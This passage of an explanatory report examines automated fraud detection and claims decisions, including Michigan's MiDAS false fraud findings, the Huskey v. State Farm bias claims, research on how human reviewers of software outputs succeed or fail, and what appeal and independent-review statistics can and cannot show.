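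The share of flags that are correct is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, c is the share of fraud that the test catches, and f is the share of honest claims that it flags. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same test would produce 900 true flags and 450 false ones, so two-thirds would be correct. An insurer can also reduce false flags by raising the score needed for a flag, but it will then miss more fraud. If the test caught only 60% of fraud and flagged 1% of honest claims, the original 10,000 claims would produce 60 true flags and 99 false ones.

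Investigators can remove many false flags, but they have to be very accurate. If they confirmed all 90 frauds and cleared nine in ten of the flagged honest claimants, about 50 honest people would still face a fraud finding, more than a third of all findings.

### How Michigan's system inferred fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' records with employers' filings and federal databases (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026, *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*). Around the same time, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud (Undark, *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*).

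One of the system's rules spread a person's earnings for a three-month quarter evenly over all 13 weeks. Kevin Grifka, a plaintiff in a federal lawsuit over the system, earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off in February. The rule assigned him $723.62 a week for the whole quarter, so he appeared to be hiding wages in the weeks when he had no job and was claiming benefits. The same could happen to anyone who lost a job partway through a quarter, so the rule could flag many of the people the scheme was meant to help.

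The same mistake could happen in workers' compensation. If the courier earned $900 a week for seven weeks of a quarter and received compensation for the other six, averaging her wages over the quarter would show her earning about $485 a week while she was unable to work.

The system also automatically treated the employer's account as correct when a claimant disagreed with it, according to Anthony Paris, a lawyer whose legal centre helped hundreds of the accused. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit, which would have made her ineligible, and the state demanded more than $13,000 from her. At a hearing years later, the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

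After flagging someone, the system sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online benefits account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these people no longer received benefits and had no reason to check the account. The system automatically issued a fraud finding if a person did not reply or chose an answer it associated with fraud.

Claimants had to repay the benefits with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Kohl calculates in *Automated Stategraft* that someone who had received $10,000 could owe $50,000 before interest. The agency sent many of the notices to old addresses, and people had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

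Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation only after the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. When he finally reached the agency by phone, it told him that he had missed the deadline to appeal. State auditors found that the agency failed to answer about 90% of calls in one month of 2014. A judge eventually dismissed the charge, but by then Russell had declared bankruptcy and gone without some of his diabetes treatment.

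### Reconciling the published figures

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later re-examined the ones it had made. The table combines the first results of that review with figures from two later announcements. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports the first results. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the May 2017 figures, and its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final ones, except for the exact number of reversals, which comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

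| Fraud findings | Re-examined | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first review | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Fully automated, final total | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Referred to an investigator, final total | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All findings, final total | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The approximate numbers were calculated from rounded percentages, so they add up to slightly more than the exact total. The final totals leave out 4,955 cases that claimants had already resolved through appeals.

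The 93% and 85% figures are compatible because the 93% figure covers only part of the automated group. If the final total includes all 22,427 findings from the first review, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining automated ones. The agency may have reviewed the weakest cases first. It may also have reclassified some findings, since it counted roughly 28,000 with staff involvement in May but only 22,589 in August.

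Later accounts often apply the 93% error rate to every finding. Kohl, for example, applies it to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 56,000 false ones. The agency's final count was 43,928, and some people had more than one. Accounts also differ on who did the first review. Cen and colleagues say it was the state's Auditor General, but Michigan Building Trades says it was the agency itself, working with the US Department of Labor.

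A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received too much but had not intended fraud. They might have had to repay the benefit, but did not owe a penalty of four times its value. In other cases the agency lacked evidence. It reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get. Some of those claimants may have worked while collecting benefits, but the averages could not prove it.

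### Why staff involvement left so many errors

In the final totals, the agency reversed fully automated findings about twice as often as findings that had gone to an investigator. Investigators may well have prevented some false accusations, but the agency did not randomly assign similar cases to the program or to staff, and its announcements don't explain why some cases went to an investigator. For instance, claimants who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to have their cases sent to one, and their answers would have given staff more information.

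It is also unclear what the staff did. The agency described these cases as having "some level of staff involvement", which could mean anything from a full investigation to a sign-off. The agency was judging its own earlier work in both groups, at different times, so it may not have applied the same standard throughout.

In the group with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals by May 2017, or about 4,950, were due to averaged wages. Staff had evidently let the same faulty calculation stand, though they may have had no authority to reject it until the US Department of Labor later disallowed it. All other reasons account for about 1,900 reversals, or 13% of the cases re-examined in that group. Much of the 47.5% reversal rate therefore came from a bad rule that both the program and the staff used, and adding more staff would not have corrected it.

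Some of the other errors might have been easier to prevent. In 15% of the reversals, about 1,030 cases, the agency contacted the claimant during the re-examination and got information it had lacked. In another 7.5%, it already had the relevant information on file, but the information had arrived after the original decision.

### Refunds and the $20 million settlement

In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit over the system. The agreement made the agency's 2015 reforms binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Trained staff now had to make every fraud finding. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Lawmakers later cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

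The agency refunded about $20.8 million, which is small compared with the penalties it had imposed, partly because it had never collected many of them. In the group with staff involvement, it owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases. Still, its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service. Some of that money came from findings the agency later upheld.

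The refunds did not cover losses such as foreclosed homes and damaged credit. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That averages roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

Some claimants were still in dispute with the agency long after it finished its re-examination. In March 2020, the director of a University of Michigan law clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 people. The agency had upheld 18,856 findings, so the dispute may be largely about how well it re-examined those cases.

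### The alleged fraud screening at State Farm

Nobody disputes that software made the automated findings in Michigan, but the two Black homeowners in Illinois who brought *Huskey v. State Farm* first have to establish what the software does. They allege that State Farm uses algorithms to separate simple claims from complex or possibly fraudulent ones, and that these tools subject Black customers to more scrutiny. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) relies mainly on a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states. The last column below gives the plaintiffs' figures for how often chance alone would produce such a gap between white and Black respondents.

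| Experience reported | White policyholders | Black policyholders | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment within a month | 39% | 30% | Below 5% |
| Request for additional material | 46% | 64% | Below 1% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | Below 10% |

The difference in requests for additional material is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a difference in contacts with staff is weaker and falls short of the usual 5% significance threshold. A New York University centre that represents the plaintiffs conducted the survey with a law firm, according to Insurance Business' *State Farm hit by class action lawsuit claiming racial discrimination*. The published comparisons do not adjust for the kind of damage, the size of the claim or the age of the house, any of which could affect how much paperwork an insurer requests.

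Riian Wynn's claim is a closer comparison. In March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off her townhouse and the three attached to it. She and a white neighbour, also a State Farm customer, filed claims on the same day for similar damage. Wynn alleges that State Farm asked her for more documents and inspections, took about three months longer to resolve her claim and covered less of the work. The similarities rule out some explanations other than race, but this is only one pair of claims, and the two customers' policies or interior damage may have differed.

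Neither the survey nor Wynn's account shows that software caused the difference. The plaintiffs argue that automated screening is the only plausible cause because every claim goes through it, but adjusters also handle the claims and could treat customers differently on their own. The plaintiffs had little information about the tools when they sued. Their original complaint alleged that State Farm used FRISS, Duck Creek's claims software or something similar, while the amended version named Salesforce and Duck Creek. In February 2024, a judge overseeing the exchange of evidence noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure" (order in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*).

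Cen and colleagues report that State Farm has since acknowledged using "almost two dozen" automated or rule-based tools to route claims and help identify possible fraud. The company maintains that employees ultimately handle each claim individually and at their own discretion. That could be true even if the tools treat Black customers unfairly. If a score determines who has to send more receipts, some people will wait longer even if an employee later decides every claim correctly.

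A better test would compare how often the tools flag Black and white customers with similar damage, and how many of those flags are correct in each group. That would require State Farm's claims data, which the plaintiffs had not received when Cen and colleagues examined the case.

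## What human reviewers catch and miss

Insurers often answer doubts about their software by saying that an employee makes the final decision, as State Farm does in the *Huskey* case. That protects a claimant only if the employee notices when the software is wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, assumes that software flags 80% of the payment errors it could detect and that staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Together they would fix 64% of those errors. If either rate fell to 60%, they would fix only 48%, so a drop in the staff's correction rate would matter as much as an equal drop in the software's detection rate.

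### What the reviewer sees and how long they have

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats oversight as effective if it reduces risk. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), takes four conditions from it. Reviewers need a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, the authority to disagree with it, and intentions that fit the role.

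Reviewers can miss an error when they lack the information that would reveal it. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents approve insurance claims and changed the policy's payment limit after the agent had read it. Claude Opus 5 rechecked the limit and was right in all ten attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in one of ten attempts, and in nine of ten when the approval screen showed the current policy, but that gain was not statistically significant after correction for the study's other tests. No people took part, but a human reviewer could face the same problem. Suppose a claim is for $5,000 with a $500 deductible, and the limit has risen from $3,000 to $4,000. An agent using the old limit would approve $3,000 instead of $4,000, and the payment would look correct to a reviewer whose screen also showed the old limit.

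For human reviewers, having enough time matters as much as having enough information. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles, where a company can win by default if the person it sues does not respond. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. Cases average 55 pages, which leaves the attorneys roughly four seconds per page. Research assistants who applied the researchers' guidelines took 14 minutes per case.

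### What happens to a reviewer who disagrees

Even reviewers with enough time may be reluctant to override the software. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a program to decide how much help each job seeker should get. Advisers could override it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' records with tax data and then demanded repayments. Its performance targets rewarded issuing more debt notices, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. According to Schwarcz, patients suing over nH Predict allege that employees who departed from its predictions faced discipline or dismissal.

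EDPS also describes an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The experiment did not cover insurance, but claims staff also work for a company that may save money when they refuse a claim.

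### Anchoring, automation bias and the work of an override

Even without pressure from a manager, seeing the software's answer first affects how a person reviews a claim. One reason is anchoring, a pull towards a figure already seen. If Colossus suggests $4,000 for the courier's shoulder, an adjuster who would otherwise have said $6,000 might settle on $4,800. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors. Overriding the software also takes more work than approving its answer, because the adjuster has to find reasons and often write them down. The adjuster also takes personal responsibility for the departure. If an approval takes 20 seconds and an override takes ten minutes, an adjuster with 100 files to finish has a strong reason to agree.

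The effect can be large among experts. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

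The suggestions were wrong much more often than a good commercial tool's would be, and the figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without them. Reading an image is also different from reading a claim file. Still, the experiment shows that expertise alone is weak protection against wrong suggestions, which matters because insurers often rely on a doctor's final approval.

Reviewers also easily miss errors in text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that doctors reviewing patient messages drafted by AI caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that Biro and colleagues (2025) had planted in them. The doctors missed omissions about as often as false statements. Leaving out the dragging foot in the back-scan example would be such an omission.

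People also defer to software more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Explanations do not always help. In an experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation.

### Law students with an AI assistant

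Worledge and colleagues tried to limit automation bias by making the software's answers easy to check. Their tool suggests whether a debt case meets each of seven legal requirements and links each answer to highlighted passages in the court file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the tool. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case.

Students using the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The table shows how often each group and the tool alone answered correctly.

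| Requirement | Students alone | Students with tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and legal time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
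| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Students with the tool accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right, but they rejected most of the tool's mistakes. They scored slightly higher than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

High accuracy can hide missed defects, as it can with triage and fraud scores. Students did 204 case reviews with the tool and 204 without it, and only six in each group involved a real defect in the record of who had owned the debt. The tool raised their accuracy from 88% to 93%, but they caught three of the six defects in each group.

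The results probably apply best to claims work that consists of comparing documents with a list, such as checking dates, policy terms and wage records. They are much less informative about decisions such as whether a worker needs surgery. The students also had a checklist, 80 minutes of training and more time than court staff, and they had no employer who would benefit from a particular answer.

### Social workers who knew more than the software

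The best evidence from real decisions comes from a US child protection agency. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's risk of going into foster care. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the teams investigated about the same share of both groups.

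The teams did not always follow the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better than the score would have done alone, though legal and practical obstacles prevented a test of the score without staff. The social workers knew what the caller had just reported, while the score relied on past records. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them from searching for a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The gains were mostly in the more complex cases.

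An adjuster who calls the courier can likewise learn things a claims model lacks, such as whether she can still raise her arm, but a doctor who signs a batch of refusals without opening the files cannot. The trial therefore supports the first kind of review, which costs more than most insurers' routine checks. However, it tested how staff chose which cases needed attention, not whether they refused a benefit.

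### Making a correct output worse

Reviewers can also introduce errors. In the last row of the table, students with the tool were less accurate than the tool alone. But they caught 17 of the 18 real mismatches between the request and the complaint, while students without the tool caught 11. They also rejected slightly more valid cases than students without it. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether missing a mismatch or rejecting a valid case does more harm.

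*Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges and algorithms. In one experiment it cites (Green and Chen, 2019), people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. In other research it cites, some judges outperformed the algorithm. An average can therefore hide that some reviewers improve decisions and others make them worse.

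Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore AI advice when it would help most. He concludes that decision-makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to AI. This works only if the software is more accurate than they are in the cases where they would overrule it. Michigan's wage-averaging rule was wrong in a predictable group of cases, and committing to defer would have kept staff from correcting it.

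Warnings about automation bias may make reviewers too distrustful of automated decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU's AI law names only this bias, which could encourage companies to design systems whose reviewers reject sound outputs. In claims work, rejecting a correct approval harms the claimant, while rejecting a correct refusal costs the insurer money.

### Green's case against oversight rules

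Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, made the best-known argument against relying on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies still make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, which helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Front-line staff can then be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching.

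Some of the evidence from insurance and benefits fits this argument. Cigna could describe refusals as medical decisions because a doctor signed them, even when the doctor spent only 1.2 seconds on each. Michigan's agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, also warn against assuming that people and machines will make up for each other's weaknesses. A slow, biased reviewer working with an inflexible program can just as easily produce a process that is slow, biased and inflexible.

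Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and support any proposed human oversight with evidence. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accepts that oversight often fails and that overseers can add errors, but treats this as a design problem. It distinguishes people who correct individual outputs from people who look for patterns across many cases and people who enforce legal duties. In Michigan, an investigator might have questioned one claimant's averaged wages, while someone looking across thousands of cases could have noticed that the rule itself was faulty. The paper proposes this framework but does not test whether it reduces errors.

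The two sides differ mainly over why reviewers fail. An employer can fix a lack of time, information or authority, but better working conditions will help only a little if people are generally bad at supervising machines. The child protection trial is good evidence that reviewers can succeed under the right conditions, so Green's first problem is not universal. The trial does less to answer the second problem, because a company can advertise human review without giving its staff those conditions. Green's demand for evidence still applies in either case, and The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* makes a similar demand while keeping the reviewer.

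### Four ways to arrange a review

The cheapest arrangement is to have a person sign off on a finished recommendation. Schwarcz considers this a weaker safeguard than having a person judge the claim first, and the mammography experiment supports that view. But the law students also saw finished recommendations and still improved. They had to answer each legal question separately, with the relevant passage in front of them, rather than approve a list of refusals with one click.

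A reviewer can record a first judgment before seeing the software's output. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). If the AI were right 90% of the time, the average gain would be about 11.6 points (0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8), but the patients whose images it got wrong would be worse off.

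A first judgment leaves a record of when the software changed the reviewer's mind, though it doesn't eliminate automation bias. The reviewer has to read the whole file, so the insurer loses most of the time it hoped to save. It could recover some of that time by asking for a first judgment only on a random sample of files, or only on files where an error would do serious harm.

A second reader can check the first reader's decision or judge the file independently. Suppose each reader misses 30% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reader relies on the first one's signature, the share missed by both could stay close to 30%. Independent reading avoids this reliance but costs twice as much. It also does not help if both readers follow the same faulty rule, as Michigan's staff did with averaged wages.

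The last option is review by someone outside the claims team. Health insurers already have this for contested refusals. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in healthcare administration, describes a process in which an appeal goes to an independent reviewer and then, if necessary, to an outside organisation. An outsider has less reason to protect the insurer's budget or a colleague's decision. But if claimants have to appeal first, outsiders never see most refusals, so an insurer would also need them to examine some uncontested files.

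### Telling review from sign-off

Time per file is the easiest measure to collect. An insurer can time careful reviewers on a sample of files and compare their pace with the usual one. A very short time shows that nobody could have read the file, but a long one proves little, since an employee may leave a file open while doing something else.

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is harder to interpret. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendation 95% of the time. They may have trusted it too much, or it may usually have been right.

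Suppose two insurers each use software that recommends 10,000 refusals, and reviewers at both override 1% of them. Assume every override is correct.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 125 | 1,000 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 10% |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 25 | 900 |
| Expected catches among 50 planted errors | 40 | 5 |

Insurers A and B both have a 1% override rate, but Insurer B sends out 36 times as many wrong refusals. To detect this difference, each insurer adds 50 files with a known mistake, such as an outdated policy limit or a summary that omits a key symptom, and counts how many its reviewers catch. Dividing the override rate by the catch rate estimates how often the software is wrong, which is 1.25% at Insurer A (1% / 0.8) and 10% at Insurer B (1% / 0.1).

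Airport security uses the same method. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they caught them. This also helps keep screeners alert when real threats are rare. An insurer would have to remove the planted files before any notice went out. The test should also include files with correct recommendations, or a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score. The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones, because obvious mistakes would overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

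Blind re-review tests real decisions by having a second person judge a sample of finished files without seeing the software's output or the first decision. Worledge and colleagues did something similar with 92 requests for default judgment in Los Angeles. The court had not rejected any of them for failing the requirements in the study, but the re-review found six with defects serious enough to prevent judgment.

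The agreement rate between the two reviews can mislead when most files are sound. Two people who each approve 95% of files at random will agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by calculating (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the Los Angeles study, reviewers agreed on the balance of the debt 92% of the time, but kappa was 0.50. The researchers therefore used three reviewers per case and took the majority view.

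A claims department that tests itself this way can choose easy errors or friendly re-reviewers. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers rely on a system. It also cites a proposal by Laux to rotate the people who do the checking so they don't become too close to the organisation.

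## From an adverse decision to appeal, mediation or a judge

Planted errors and blind re-review can reveal a wrong decision without the claimant's help, but an appeal depends on her. She has to know that the insurer decided against her, understand why and object before a deadline. The reason the insurer gives often determines who will hear her objection.

### What the notice tells the claimant

Since 1 January 2026, US health insurers have had to give specific reasons when they refuse prior authorization, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), an older federal law that covers private employers' benefit plans, also requires specific reasons, in language members can understand. If a health plan relied on an internal rule or guideline, it must include the rule in the denial notice or offer a free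 copy.

Neither requirement expressly obliges the insurer to mention software. A fixed list such as Cigna's PxDx would probably count as an internal rule, so a patient could ask for the entry that led to the refusal. It is less clear that a model's score would count. Allstate promised in its agreement with regulators to mention Colossus to injury claimants.

Some notices do not name the person responsible. Braden Nanez suffered a brain injury at work in California in 2020, and in August 2025 his doctor requested attendant care at home, 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The insurer's side replied with an unsigned letter from an unnamed person, who called the request incomplete because it lacked details such as frequency and duration. The Workers' Compensation Appeals Board's *Nanez v. 3 Stonedeggs, Inc* (2026) reproduces a judge's finding that the insurer had cited a regulation that does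 not exist. Nothing in the decision suggests that software wrote the letter, but Nanez could not have told from the letter whether a person or software wrote it.

A vague reason can also make it hard to tell which appeals are available. In the US marketplaces, where people buy individual health plans under the Affordable Care Act, patients have a right to external review only for certain types of claim. Insurers attributed 5% of their refusals of in-network claims to medical necessity in 2024, 25% to administrative reasons and 36% to "other", according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers report these categories to the government, and their letters to patients may be more precise. But many patients don't know that external review exists. In a 2023 survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency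 or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

Gartner (2025) points out in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* that patients may also lack their full contract or medical records, or not know who funds their plan. Gartner compiled past cases to train software that predicts from a patient's short description whether an external appeal will succeed. The researchers quoted by Stanford Health Policy suggest that AI could also draft appeals and make insurers' letters easier to understand. An insurer could use predictions about appeals to correct weak refusals before sending them. A similar model, trained on who appeals, could show the insurer which wrong refusals nobody is likely to contest.

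### How often people appeal and win

Few people appeal, and their chances of success vary greatly between schemes. The table combines KFF's marketplace figures with three other sources. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers all Medicare Advantage insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers nursing facility admissions at 19 of those insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the 2025 figures. The last column is the product of the two before it.

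| Type of refusal | Period | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Reversed, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, bills after treatment | 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing admission | June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Medicare Advantage, standard prior authorization | 2025 | not reported | 67% | unknown |
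| Marketplace, standard prior authorization | 2025 | not reported | 43% | unknown |

The 2024 reversal rate for Medicare Advantage, 80.7%, includes partial reversals and covers every insurer, while the 2025 rate, 67%, covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. The drop therefore does not show that first decisions improved.

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which probably helps patients win. The inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look more carefully at the first appeal. Marketplace patients have to request external review themselves, and they did so in only about 4% of the cases where insurers upheld a refusal.

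Of every 100 refusals of nursing facility care, patients or their providers appealed 18 and insurers reversed 17, leaving 83 in place. NaviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, handled half of the requests and refused 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that patients contested. The inspector general's summary does not mention whether nH Predict played any part in these refusals. Reversal rates were much lower for other post-acute care, at 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to ASHE, an association for people who manage healthcare buildings.

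### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses 80. If every appeal reaches the right answer, 80 of those refusals were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has checked the other 900, so an overturn rate of 80% is compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from 8% (80 errors, if the other 900 were all right) to 98% (980 errors, if they were all wrong).

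If a is the share of refusals that people appeal and r is the share of appeals that succeed, the error rate is between a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r). For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the range is 9% to 98%. For marketplace bills, it is almost 0% to almost 100%, so we can learn almost nothing from the appeals about refusals as a whole.

The true error rate depends on why patients don't appeal. If they mostly give up when their case is weak, the 900 unexamined refusals contain few errors. But those refusals could be wrong nearly as often as the contested ones if patients give up because they are ill or the letter confused them.

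In 2019, Medicare Advantage patients appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than 80% of the time, so appeals corrected at least 6% of all refusals. The inspector general's review, which did not depend on patients appealing, found that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's rules. Wrong refusals were therefore perhaps twice as common as successful appeals, but far less common than the overturn rate might suggest. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of refusals.

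A reversal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. If that explains 30 of the 80 reversals in the example, reviewers misjudged only 50 of the contested files given the information they had. The other 30 were errors only if the insurer should have asked for the documents before refusing.

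### Independent medical review in California

The pattern is almost the reverse in California workers' compensation, where reviewers uphold about nine in ten contested treatment refusals. The state handles these disputes through independent medical review, in which an outside doctor decides from written records whether the treatment is necessary.

An adjuster can approve the scan for the warehouse worker with the back injury, but only a doctor can refuse or reduce it. Suppose the doctor refuses it on day 14 without reading the letter about the worker's dragging foot. The worker receives a form, already filled in, which he must sign and send within 30 days, with a copy of the refusal, to Maximus, the company that runs the reviews for the state.

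Maximus then asks the insurer for the relevant medical reports from the six months before the refusal. A doctor compares those reports with the state's treatment guidelines and decides without examining the worker. The decision binds both sides. If the worker loses or doesn't appeal, the refusal applies for 12 months to the same request from the same medical practice, unless the requesting doctor documents a relevant change in the facts.

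*Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes* (Young and Bullis, 2026) reports that the median review in 2025 took 30 days from application to decision. If the worker applied on the day of the refusal, he would typically get an answer on day 44. His insurer's software would have approved the same scan automatically on day 43, so an appeal at that pace is almost useless to him, even if he wins.

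He could ask for an expedited review, which takes about three days and is meant for serious and imminent threats to health. His foot might well qualify, but someone has to recognise the symptom as a sign of such a threat. Maximus decided only 208 expedited cases in 2024, compared with 141,621 standard ones, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *2025 Independent Medical Review (IMR) Report* (2025).

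### What a 90% uphold rate can show

Young and Bullis, who work for a research institute of California's workers' compensation industry, found that reviewers upheld 89.8% of refusals and reductions in 2025. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026) gives a matching overturn rate of 10.2%, down from 12.7% in 2024. Reviewers upheld 93.9% of acupuncture refusals but only 79.9% in a category made up mostly of requests for consultations.

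These are percentages of treatments, and one case can involve several. In the last quarter of 2024, reviewers approved at least one disputed treatment in 14.1% of cases. A worker's chance of getting at least one treatment approved is therefore somewhat higher than the approval rate per treatment.

Young and Bullis interpret the high uphold rate as a sign that insurers' doctors follow the guidelines closely, which is plausible because the outside doctor applies the same guidelines. But the outside doctor also sees the insurer's decision and could anchor on it. Having doctors re-review a sample of cases without seeing that decision would test for this. Agreement about a guideline also doesn't show that the guideline suits the patient, or that the file contained the fact that mattered.

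The busiest 1% of doctors, 81 people, made 42% of the treatment requests that reached a decision in 2025, so they have a large influence on the figures. If some of them routinely ask for more than the guidelines allow, the overall rate may be a poor guide to the prospects of a worker whose doctor rarely has a request refused.

The contrast with Medicare Advantage also does not show that California's insurers are more accurate. Most Medicare Advantage reversals come from the insurer itself, sometimes after it receives missing documents. California's figures cover outside reviews of decisions that a doctor has already made.

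Some disputes never get a review. Maximus rejected almost 16,000 applications as ineligible in 2024. In about half of these (8,396, up from 4,892 in 2023), the insurer's reviewer had refused the treatment because requested information had not arrived, without deciding whether the treatment was necessary. In these cases, the worker depends on the doctor to send the information and obtain a new decision.

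### When a judge can still decide treatment

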